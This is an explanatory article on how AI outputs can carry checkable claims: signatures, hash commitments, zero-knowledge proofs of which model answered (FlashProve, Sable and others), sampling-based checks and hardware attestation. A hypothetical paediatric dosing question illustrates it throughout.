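# Inspection tags and machine-verifiable commitments for AI outputs

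## What inspection tags and verifiable commitments are

An inspection tag is a statement that accompanies an AI system's output and describes it: which model produced it, what sources and reasoning went into it, how likely it is to be right, what its limits are, or what checks someone ran. A verifiable commitment is a claim that someone fixes in advance, or binds to an output, so that a machine can later detect whether they broke it. Many tags are plain text, which a reader can only believe or disbelieve. Others come with a signature, a cryptographic proof or a certificate (data that lets a simple program check the answer itself). The two kinds can look identical on a screen. Even a successful check usually establishes something narrower than whether the answer is reliable, which is what the reader wants to know.

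### A tagged answer

In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The model answers 300 milligrams, and the answer comes with a four-field tag.

| Field | Content | What the nurse takes on trust | What a machine could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | MedModel 3 | That the provider ran this model and not a cheaper one | A signature over the name or, with far more work, a proof that ties the answer to a published fingerprint of the model |
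| Sources and reasoning | A children's formulary; 15 mg per kg × 20 kg = 300 mg | That this source and this reasoning produced the answer | That the formulary contains the 15 mg rule, and that 15 × 20 is 300 |
| Confidence | 90% | That the number means something for this question | Nothing from one answer; over many, whether about 90% of the answers with this figure turn out right |
| Check performed | Dose calculator run, result within range | That the check suits this patient | Whether the calculator's log holds a matching call |

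The nurse has no way to confirm the model name, though it looks like the simplest field. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a system for proving which model answered a request, and lists substitutions a provider could quietly make: running a smaller model, storing the weights at lower precision, cutting the context short, reducing the reasoning budget, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. Each of these saves money, and at low rates of substitution users can't detect it from the visible text. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, raises the same problem with attribution, which today rests on the serving party's own account. A signature over the name is of limited help because, as Song points out, the signer is the party under suspicion, but it does give the hospital a statement that the provider cannot later disown.

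The sources field raises two separate questions: whether the source supports the answer, and whether the model used it. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) addresses support. It presents an AI system that writes data-driven articles and links every finding either to the line of code behind a number or to an outside article. The paper claims that these links make findings traceable, but explicitly does not claim that the findings are correct. *ProvenAI* (2026) addresses use by distinguishing the documents a system nominally drew on from those that actually affected its output. To test whether the model used the formulary for the dose, one could remove the formulary and ask again. If the model still answers 300 milligrams, it may not have used the formulary the first time, though the test is not conclusive because the model may have learned the same rule in training.

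For the last field, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) shows how a self-written tag and a checkable record can work together. Its method adds an instruction to every model call to append structured notes on what the model's statements rest on. Claude complied about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%; the method treats any answer without notes as ungrounded. The notes depend on the model's cooperation, but a program can compare them with receipts, which are records of the calls the model made to outside tools. It catches a receipt number that does not exist, a figure that differs from the recorded one, or a report of "no results" where the receipt shows some. This comparison would catch an invented run of the dose calculator, but not a real run that used another child's weight.

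No standard defines "inspection tag"; the phrase describes several competing formats. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document that engineers circulate before a standard exists. It lists several related drafts, including signed action receipts for AI agents, signed decision receipts for access control, and a receipt for models that run inside protected hardware. Flores's text is another draft, with its own signed seal.

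A working set of tags does exist inside Song's paper, which labels its technical claims by the kind of support they have.

| Tag | What it marks | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Def | A definition or design choice | Nobody needs to; it is a stipulation |
| Paper | A mathematical proof in the paper or its companion documents | A mathematician who reads it |
| Lean | A statement proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs | A computer |
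| Assume | A cryptographic, software or systems assumption | Nobody within the paper; the results depend on it |
| Meas | A measurement, with the model and machine named | Anyone who repeats it on similar equipment |
| Est | A calculation from measured quantities | A reader who redoes the arithmetic |
| Open | A question left for later work | Nobody yet |

The tags help a reader who knows no cryptography decide how much weight to give each number. Song says one contrived way of cheating could leave only about 4% of the computation looking bad, and tags that figure as an estimate. Song tags the throughput results as measurements and lists the model and graphics card beside them. Only the Lean tag comes with a proof that a machine can check, and the 696 Lean declarations cover an abstract version of the protocol. Song lists the link from that version to the program that builds the real proofs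 among the things no machine has checked. The choice of tag for each claim is also Song's own.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and proofs

The checkable tags rest on a few tools from cryptography. The most basic is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives its two key properties. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output (the function is one-way), and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output (it is collision-resistant). A hash can therefore serve as a file's fingerprint. If the nurse's copy of the answer has the same hash as the provider's copy, the two copies are the same, but the match doesn't show whether the answer is any good.

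A commitment scheme uses such a function to fix a value now and disclose it later. Suppose the hospital wants to compare the assistant with a pharmacist. The provider should fix the model's answer before the pharmacist gives a verdict, but keep it hidden, since seeing it might sway the pharmacist.

1. The provider picks a long random string *r*, joins it to the answer *m* ("300 mg"), computes the hash *C* = H(*r*, *m*), and sends *C* to the hospital.
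2. The pharmacist writes down a dose.
3. The provider reveals *r* and *m*. The hospital computes H(*r*, *m*) and compares the result with *C*.

The scheme is binding because, to switch to 250 mg after seeing the pharmacist's figure, the provider would have to find another random string that gives the same *C*, which would be a collision. It is also hiding because the random string prevents the pharmacist from guessing the value. Without it, the pharmacist could hash "1 mg", "2 mg" and so on up to "1000 mg" and find the match almost instantly. No scheme can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding. If *C* hides the value perfectly, some opening must exist for every possible dose, and a provider with unlimited computing power could find one. Practical schemes therefore rely on the limits of real computers for at least one of the two properties. The comparison in step 3 doesn't test whether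 the dose is correct, so it would succeed even if 300 mg were the wrong dose.

A provider can create a model fingerprint in the same way, by publishing a short commitment to one exact set of weights (the numbers that training produced). Any later claim about "MedModel 3" then refers only to those weights.

When there are many values to commit to, a Merkle tree saves space. For a log of four answers, the provider hashes each answer, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single root, which it publishes. To show that the third answer belongs to the log, the provider hands over that answer, the hash of the fourth, and the joint hash of the first two. The nurse's software uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published one. The number of hashes the provider must hand over grows very slowly with the size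 of the log. For about a million answers it is 20, or 640 bytes at the common length of 32 bytes each. The method shows that an answer is in the log, but it can't detect answers the provider never entered.

A digital signature links data to a signer. The signer applies a private key to the data, usually to its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, this provides the origin of the data, its integrity, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. It does not keep the data secret. Identifying the signer depends on where the public key came from. A forger can write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will verify. *AI Attestation Receipts* therefore requires the verifier to get the key by a separate route, because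 a key inside the receipt shows that the contents are intact but not who issued them.

Finally, proofs concern computations. In *Verifiable Computing*, Thaler describes a prover that solves a problem, tells a verifier the answer, and then proves that the answer is right. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement is true, and keeps other information, such as the model's weights, hidden.

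Soundness always applies to an exact statement. Suppose a provider commits to every step of a long computation, and the verifier then checks 20 steps chosen at random. The provider must commit first, because a provider who knew the 20 steps beforehand could do only those honestly. If half of the steps are false, the check misses them all with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. If only 1% are false, it misses them all with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence that less than half of the steps are false, but almost no evidence that all of them are true. Checking 2,000 steps would reduce the 82% to about two in a billion, but would require more work from both sides.

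### Five claims that are easy to confuse

With these tools, we can distinguish at least five claims that a check on the nurse's tag might support.

- The record is unaltered: the nurse is reading what the provider sent.
- This model ran: MedModel 3 produced the answer, and not a cheaper substitute.
- The stated reasoning is the real reasoning: multiplying 15 by the child's weight is how the model got to 300.
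- This answer is correct: 300 milligrams is the right dose for this child.
- This system is reliable: across the patients and questions it meets, the assistant is right often enough to use.

Any of them can hold while another fails. An output that gives the wrong dose can still have a valid signature. NTIA's *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, warns that authentication does not make content true, and that missing authentication does not by itself show anything about the content. An answer can also be wrong when the right model produced it, or correct when a cheaper model was substituted, as with a simple task like multiplying 15 by 20.

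Reasoning is separate from origin. *AI Identity* (2026), which surveys standards for AI agents, notes that provenance can prove where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why it acts as it does. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft on tamper-evident records of agent conversations, acknowledges that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from whatever produced its actions. The record would then preserve a misleading account. Even a faithful account may describe bad reasoning. If the model ignored the child's liver disease, the multiplication can be both how it reached the answer and where it went wrong.

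A reliable system can also give a wrong answer, and an unreliable one can sometimes guess right. An assistant that gets 990 doses in 1,000 right still gets ten wrong, and the nurse can't tell from its record whether this child's dose is one of the ten.

The five are somewhat related. Past test results for MedModel 3 can be relevant to this dose only if MedModel 3 produced it, so evidence about which model ran is useful even though it doesn't show whether the paracetamol dose is correct.

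### Where the programme began

Early efforts to make statements about AI checkable focused on companies rather than single answers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed a problem many people had already noticed. More than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a developer followed them. The report argued that people trust aeroplanes because of the laws, norms and institutions around them, not because of the manufacturers' publicity.

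The report's remedy was the verifiable claim, a statement precise enough to be false that evidence and argument can support or undermine. The report acknowledged that this is a looser standard than cryptographers use, since most such claims could only be judged likely or unlikely. Its examples range from a promise to follow stated rules on data use, which an auditor could test, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which I suspect no auditor could test.

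The report grouped its mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware, and drew ten recommendations from them. The institutional mechanisms were outside audits, red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), bounties for finding bias or safety problems, and sharing of information about incidents. The software mechanisms were audit trails modelled on aircraft flight recorders, research into how models work internally, and methods that protect private data. The hardware proposals were security features for AI chips, exact accounting of computing power, and public funding for academic computing so that people outside industry could test industry's claims.

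Brundage and colleagues seem to have anticipated the nurse's problem. They wanted customers of a cloud service to have assurance that it was not running a less powerful model than advertised. The hardware for this was immature. Secure enclaves, isolated areas of a chip that protect a program from the rest of the machine, existed on general-purpose processors but not on specialised AI accelerators. That gap has since narrowed. Song cites tests of protected execution on Nvidia's H100 chip in which throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

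The report also borrowed a practice from safety engineering that later work on tags could use more of. Engineers who argue that a nuclear plant is safe separate the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. A tag usually contains a claim and sometimes evidence. A nurse who concludes from a valid signature that 300 milligrams is safe has supplied the missing argument, and it is a bad one. Brundage and colleagues wrote that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

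People disagree about which signals deserve trust. Advocates of inference proofs want the provider to prove mathematically which model answered. Others accept having to trust more in exchange for lower cost, and rely on attestation (signed statements, usually from hardware, about which software ran), signed logs and repeated computation. Supporters of content credentials want each piece of content to carry a signed history of its origin and edits. Another approach is to have the model report its reasoning, confidence and limits. Where a task allows it, some researchers want the answer to include a proof of its correctness, so that it no longer matters who or what produced it. Sceptics of tagging would instead test the system over many cases and judge each answer by that record.

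## The case for proving cryptographically which model answered

A signature over the name "MedModel 3" proves only that the provider claims to have used that model. Advocates of inference proofs want the hospital to be able to check the claim without relying on the provider's word. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights once and then attaches a proof to each answer. The hospital's computer uses the proof to check that the weights behind the fingerprint produce this answer to this question, without seeing the weights. Anyone else with the question, answer, proof and fingerprint can repeat the check later.

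The idea reached a wider public on 2 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the uses Anthropic has in mind, of which outside evaluation may be the most important. A safety institute that tests a model over the internet can't know whether the public later gets the same one. The substitute could be a cheaper model, but Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) also mentions a stronger model swapped in to inflate results. With proofs, the institute could check whether the fingerprint of the model it tested matches that of the model behind the public service. A hospital could notice if an intruder on the provider's server was altering answers, which an honest provider might miss. A regulator could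 require a company to prove that it serves only approved models, and Enter.co's *FlashProve* notes that the regulator wouldn't need to see the weights or the hardware.

The alternatives require more trust. Song objects that attested hardware shifts trust to the chip maker, and that fingerprints of a model's internal activity help only a verifier who already has the weights, which the hospital will never have.

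### From weights to a proof

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a table of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by tables of weights and passes the result on. At the end, the model scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A proof has to cover all of these steps.

1. The provider rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic and publishes a fingerprint of the rewritten weights.
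2. When a question arrives, the provider runs the rewritten model on it and commits to the trace, the record of all intermediate values.
3. The provider proves that every matrix product in the trace is right.
4. It does the same for the steps between the matrix products, which need a different method.
5. The hospital checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the answer.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for models with public weights, explains why the model must be rewritten in whole numbers. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds the 4 first, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and to 4 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors change the order with the size of the batch, among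 other things, so there is no single correct output to prove. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order. Sable therefore rounds all weights to whole numbers between −127 and 127 and specifies every later rounding too. For example, a weight of 0.4173 might become 107, and the computer would later divide the whole column by 256.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, so most of a proof concerns claims of the form C = AB. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, trace a shortcut for checking such claims to a 1977 paper by Freivalds. Suppose A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and the provider claims C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a vector r, here (1, 2), and multiplies both sides of C = AB by it.

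- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and A times (17, 23) is (63, 143).
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two results match. If the provider had written 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail.

A provider who knew r beforehand could still cheat. For example, a bottom row of 45 and 49 is wrong but would pass the check, because 45 + 98 is also 143. The verifier therefore has to choose r at random after the provider has fixed C. Proof systems also do their arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. For any wrong C, at most one in p choices of r lets the error cancel, and Sable uses a p of about two billion. Multiplying two matrices of 5,120 rows and columns takes about 134 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 79 million.

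Checking arithmetic by remainders can let false claims pass. Since 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, a check modulo 7 would accept the claim that 3 × 5 = 1. Solberg deals with this by bounding every quantity in the model. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, which is smaller than the prime, at close to 2³¹.

The hospital can't use the shortcut as it stands, because the verifier has to multiply by A and B, and B holds the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, avoids this by reducing a claim about whole matrices to a claim about single numbers. It starts by writing each matrix as a formula. If the rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, the entry of A in row x and column y is 1 + 2x + y. The formula for B is 5 + 2x + y, and for C it is 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. These formulas also give values where the matrices have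 no entries, such as row 2 and column 3.

1. The verifier picks a random row and column, say 2 and 3. The formula for C gives 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100.
2. By the definition of a matrix product, 100 should equal A(2, k) × B(k, 3) summed over k = 0 and k = 1. The provider sends the general expression for that product, (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 40 and 60, and confirms that they add up to 100.
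3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4. The expression gives 40 + 72 + 32 = 144, so A(2, 4) × B(4, 3) should be 144. It is, since the two values are 9 and 16.

At the end, the verifier needs one value of A and one value of B. The provider supplies the value of B by opening its commitment to the weights at that single point. A is the output of the previous layer, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof continues backwards, layer by layer, from the answer back to the question.

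If the provider replaced 50 with 51, the formula for C would give 106 in step 1, and the provider would need a false expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratic expressions agree for at most two values of k, so a random k almost certainly exposes the lie. Larger matrices need more rounds of steps 2 and 3, but a width of 5,120 needs only 13.

### Softmax and lookup tables

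Additions and multiplications can't directly express some of the steps between the matrix products. The most important of these steps is softmax, which helps set how much attention the model gives each earlier token. The model first computes a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It uses the exponential function, which makes high scores count for much more than low ones.

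Proof systems replace the exponential in softmax with a table of precomputed values. Sable's table starts at 1,024 for the highest score and decreases as scores fall further below it. For scores of 3, 2 and 1, a table of this kind gives 1,024, 377 and 139. Dividing each by their total of 1,540 gives shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which match exact softmax to one decimal place.

The provider then has to prove that every value it used really comes from the table. One method turns each lookup into a fraction. Suppose the table contains 5, 6 and 7, and the provider looked up 5 twice and 7 once. For an unknown Z,

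1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 7) = 2/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 6) + 1/(Z − 7).

The left side lists the lookups, and the right side lists the table entries with the number of times each was used. If the provider had slipped in an 8, the right side would have no matching 1/(Z − 8) term, and the two sides would differ for almost every Z, so the verifier tests one random Z. Real tables contain pairs of an input and its output, and the protocol first merges each pair into one number with a random multiplier. Since the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about two billion, that many copies of the same false value would add up to zero and go undetected. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups that are each too small to hold that many copies.

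The tables seem to do little harm to the model. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) used tables with 65,536 entries for softmax and similar steps in small models. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.0001.

### Removing the conversation

So far, the verifier has made each random choice, and has had to make it after the provider's commitment. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves 506,000 such choices, so exchanging a message for each would be impractical. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider makes the choices itself by hashing everything it has sent so far and using the result as the next random number. Changing an earlier value changes the hash unpredictably, so the provider can't steer r towards a convenient value. The verifier recomputes the same hashes without exchanging messages with the provider, so the proof can be a file that anyone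 can check.

Without interaction, the provider can retry in private. It can prepare a false trace, see which challenge the hash gives, and start again with a small change if the challenge would expose it. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt for a simple version of this attack on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At that rate, a false claim with a one in 1,000 chance of passing would get through after about 12.5 seconds on average. Proofs without interaction therefore need an error probability too low for any realistic number of retries to overcome. Solberg calculates an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻³⁹ chance of success.

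### What a proof costs

In 2024, Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, which extended proofs to models with 13 billion weights. Solberg reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens, and Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, report a proof size of around 200 KB. Progress since then has been fast. Most of the figures for FlashProve below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and those for Sable come from Solberg.

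| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (November 2026) | Sable (November 2026) | Sable, long input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 16 billion active per token | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights |
| Tokens per request | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Proving time on one graphics card | 803 s | 223 s for 24 requests | 92.5 s | 397.5 s |
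| Overhead over normal inference | – | 72 to 94 times | about 90 times (50 times its own integer engine) | 41 times its own integer engine |
| Proof size | about 200 KB | 19 MB | 135 MiB | 346 MiB |
| Checking time | – | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | 19 s on one core | 40 s on one core |
| Weights hidden | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5 are 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's per weight and per token. Solberg notes that the newer graphics card accounts for part of the gain, and that zkLLM hides the weights while Sable doesn't. On Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's paper. FlashProve, at 110 tokens per second, is more than 5,000 times faster. According to Enter.co, Anthropic credits its model Claude with the improvements, which came from new uses of tools in the cryptographic literature.

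Other projects made different trade-offs. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves entire replies rather than single tokens, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and a check takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The model writes a reply one token at a time, but the proof needs only a single pass over the question and the finished reply, which shows what the model would have chosen at every position. Wang's NanoZK proves each layer separately, so many machines can work in parallel. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. The proofs for 12 layers total only 83 KB. But Wang measured whole layers only in very small models on an ordinary processor. The estimate for GPT-2, about 14 minutes if the layers run one after another, is a projection.

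Solberg estimates that, at a public rental price, a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. A hospital could probably afford that for a dose. A chat service couldn't multiply its computing bill by 90, but it may not have to prove every answer. Whole-number inference is exactly repeatable, so the provider can rebuild the trace and produce the proof later, when a customer asks. If customers picked one answer in a hundred at random, an overhead of 90 times per proof would slightly less than double the total bill. Proving requests together also saves time, because much of the work concerns the weights, which are the same for every request. Lim and Yong proved 12 requests together 6.5 times faster than proving them separately. In Sable, though, whoever checks a shared proof sees data from all the requests in it, so a provider can't combine different customers' questions.

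The last row of the table matters most for companies that keep their weights secret. Each Sable proof reveals a small random part of an encoded copy of the weights. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a customer could reconstruct the whole model with linear algebra. This is harmless for Qwen, which anyone can download, but a provider of a closed model would in effect be publishing its weights. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but each use weakens that protection, so the provider has to repeat the 39-minute preparation after about 16 million requests. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes to produce might leak information about the weights.

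### Checking only a sample

Another way to reduce the proving work is to prove only part of each computation, as with the 20 randomly chosen steps in the earlier example. If a share s of the pieces in a committed trace is wrong and the provider has to prove k randomly chosen pieces, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Song's FlashProve-Next, which is a separate project from Anthropic's despite its name, uses this formula. It draws samples from three pools and weights them by how much computation each piece requires. The number of samples depends on how much bad computation the verifier will tolerate.

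| Share of the work that may be bad | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Proving cost compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The number of samples needed depends on how freely a cheating provider can retry. Song wants the provider to have at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, so each attempt can have at most about a 2⁻¹⁰⁴ chance. The published sample counts all fit a slightly stricter limit of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If half of the work is bad, each sample halves the cheater's chances, so 105 samples are enough. If a tenth is bad, each sample reduces them by only a tenth, so it takes 691 samples, since 0.9⁶⁹¹ is about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. When the randomness comes from an outside source, the provider can't retry as freely, so Song uses only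 153 samples in total for a weaker target of about one in a million.

Song admits that a provider could skip nearly half of the computation on every request and still pass. The defence is that a provider trying to save money wouldn't cheat this way. Sending a question to a cheaper model makes every piece of the computation wrong, and mixing two models to stay just below the threshold would mean keeping both in memory to save less than half the cost. This argument is reasonable for such providers, but much weaker for an attacker who changes the dose from 300 to 800 milligrams and leaves everything else intact. Song explicitly excludes small tampering with the output from the system's guarantees.

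Lim and Yong reduced the work of proving further and produced a proof for a model with 70 billion weights. They divided its computation into 163 pieces, always proved the two that handle the question and the answer, and sampled three of the other 161. The proof took 21 minutes to make and 46 seconds to check. However, a single bad piece among the 161 would escape 98% of the time. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for an even chance of finding it, and 160 for a 95% chance. To stop retries, Lim and Yong propose that an auditor record the provider's commitment before anyone draws the random challenge. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with sampling in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Their method opens randomly chosen paths through a committed trace, and they tested it on Llama-2-7B.

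### The model in the proof and the model in use

Every full proof in the cost table covers a whole-number version of the model, but providers normally serve a floating-point version. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles and found that they agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Models compressed to 8 bits by two common methods agreed with the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions. Lim and Yong found about 85% agreement for a much smaller model. Solberg's account of FlashProve gives higher agreement, 93.2% and 90.6% on two sets of text.

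Small differences add up over a reply. If 6.8% of tokens differ and the differences are independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. This is consistent with a result Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the integer model's top choices, and none matched at every position. They only scored the replies and did not run full proofs. An honest provider serving the ordinary model would fail the exact check on all 192, so failing it is not evidence of substitution.

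Solberg's answer is to serve the integer model itself, so that the hospital gets exactly what the proof covers. This lowers quality modestly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the integer version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% against 83.2% for the original, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0% against 88.6%. It is also slower, taking about 1.9 seconds for a request that a standard 8-bit engine handles in about 1.1. Much of the quality loss looks repairable. Replacing the lookup table with exact softmax did not help, but using 12 bits instead of 8 for one part of the attention step removed 37% of the gap in perplexity. Solberg estimates that a provable version of this change would raise proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

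FlashProve can replace the exact check with a looser policy that accepts any token the integer model rates highly enough, even if it isn't the top choice. This makes ordinary replies more likely to pass, but it does the same for text from elsewhere that the model rates highly. Ticong notes that acceptance no longer shows how the text was produced.

Song rejects the integer model and checks the floating-point computation that took place. For each sampled piece, the proof starts from the inputs the server recorded, recomputes the result, and accepts any output within the rounding error that the hardware could have caused. Rounding errors can't build up from one piece to the next, because each piece starts from recorded values. In tests on 1.85 million blocks of matrix work, the method never rejected an honest result. However, a provider could skip some computation and stay within the tolerance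 by ignoring earlier tokens that get very little attention. Song's upper estimate of the computation saved this way is 12 to 15% at about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000. The approach is also at an earlier stage. Its headline proof is for a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of graphics card time, and still lacks a complete argument that it hides everything it should.

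### How much of the reply a proof covers

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the model processes, but under the default settings the proof checks the choice of only one token, the one that follows the 1,024-token window. If that token is "300" and the next is "milligrams", the proof does not cover "milligrams". An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against the looser criterion. Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed, so providers have little reason to use the narrower check.

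Truncation is a related problem. Suppose the model writes "Give 300 milligrams, but not if the child has liver disease", and someone cuts the reply after "milligrams". Solberg points out that FlashProve would still accept the cut reply as a valid shorter one. Sable's proof includes the rule for when the model stops, so the cut reply would fail.

Providers often choose tokens partly at random to make the text more varied, and a provider that controls the random draws can pick the answer it likes. FlashProve doesn't check this step. In Sable, the hospital sends a random number with its question. A hash of that number, the fingerprint, the question and the settings determines every later draw. Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens weights of 600, 300 and 100. If the draw between 0 and 999 is 720, it falls in the second token's range, and no other choice will pass. A provider could still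 refuse to answer until it receives a number that suits it, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

Customers would notice the length limit first. A window of 1,024 tokens is shorter than many patient records. Sable reaches 16,384, but the attention step compares every token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the length. Sable ran out of memory on a 96 GB card at 32,000 tokens. The hospital also needs the complete input to check a Sable proof, including any hidden instructions that the provider puts before each question, but providers often keep those instructions secret. Song's design commits to the hidden instructions without revealing them.

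### Who vouches for the fingerprint

A proof connects an answer to a model's fingerprint, but the hospital also needs separate evidence that the fingerprint belongs to MedModel 3. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights and "not a marketing name". If the hospital gets the fingerprint from the provider along with the answer, the provider could commit to a cheaper model, call it MedModel 3, and produce valid proofs.

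For a model with public weights this is easy to solve, because anyone can download the weights, convert them with the published program and compute the fingerprint. For a closed model, someone independent has to vouch for the fingerprint, and an outside evaluator seems the natural choice. If the provider attaches proofs to its answers during the tests, the evaluator can publish the fingerprint it saw with its report, and the hospital can compare that with the fingerprint behind its own answers. Neither needs to see the weights, and the provider's name for the model hardly matters. Proofs about the test scores themselves are a separate task.

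Even a genuine fingerprint doesn't show that customers are getting what they pay for. Gong and colleagues show that a valid proof does not establish that the committed model did as much work as its advertised size implies. A hospital that pays for a larger model because it expects better answers would do better to look at test results than at the number of weights.

The hospital also depends on the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve comes with two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, and Anthropic proved that it accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The fast one, written in C++, has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, and that people still have to compare them by hand. The program that produces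 the proofs matters less, because a mistake there can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, although it could leak the weights.

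## The case for attested hardware, signed logs and repeated computation

A hospital that lets a cloud company store its patients' records already trusts that company with a lot. If it will also trust someone, such as a chip maker or an auditor, to say which model answered, it can get evidence with far less computing than a proof requires. In the tests mentioned earlier, protected execution slowed a chip by about 15% at most, whereas a proof takes dozens of times as much computing as running the model alone. The provider can also keep serving its ordinary floating-point model, so the evidence applies to the model in use.

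The three forms of evidence are hardware attestation, signed logs that expose later changes, and recomputation, in which someone runs the model again and compares the results.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the software

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area of a machine, such as a secure enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how such an environment can serve a model. Even the operating system can't read the environment's memory, and its debugging features are off, so nobody can watch or alter the program as it runs. The evidence about the software comes from measured boot.

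1. As the server starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software before it runs, and folds each hash into a running value. With three pieces, the final value is H(H(H(0, firmware), operating system), model server), so a change to any piece changes the result.
2. The hardware signs this value with a private key that never leaves it. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
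3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects for the approved software.
4. If the two match, a key server releases the keys that decrypt the customer's question or the model's weights.

The last step enforces the check. If a provider alters the software, step 1 produces a different value, and the provider gets no keys and has nothing to run.

A model server is a large program that changes often, and someone would have to approve each new version. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes putting only a small loader in the protected environment. The loader decrypts data, passes it to the AI chips and encrypts the result. The rest of the server handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it without affecting security. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only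 after several engineers have reviewed it. Anthropic presented the design as early research and said it would still rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

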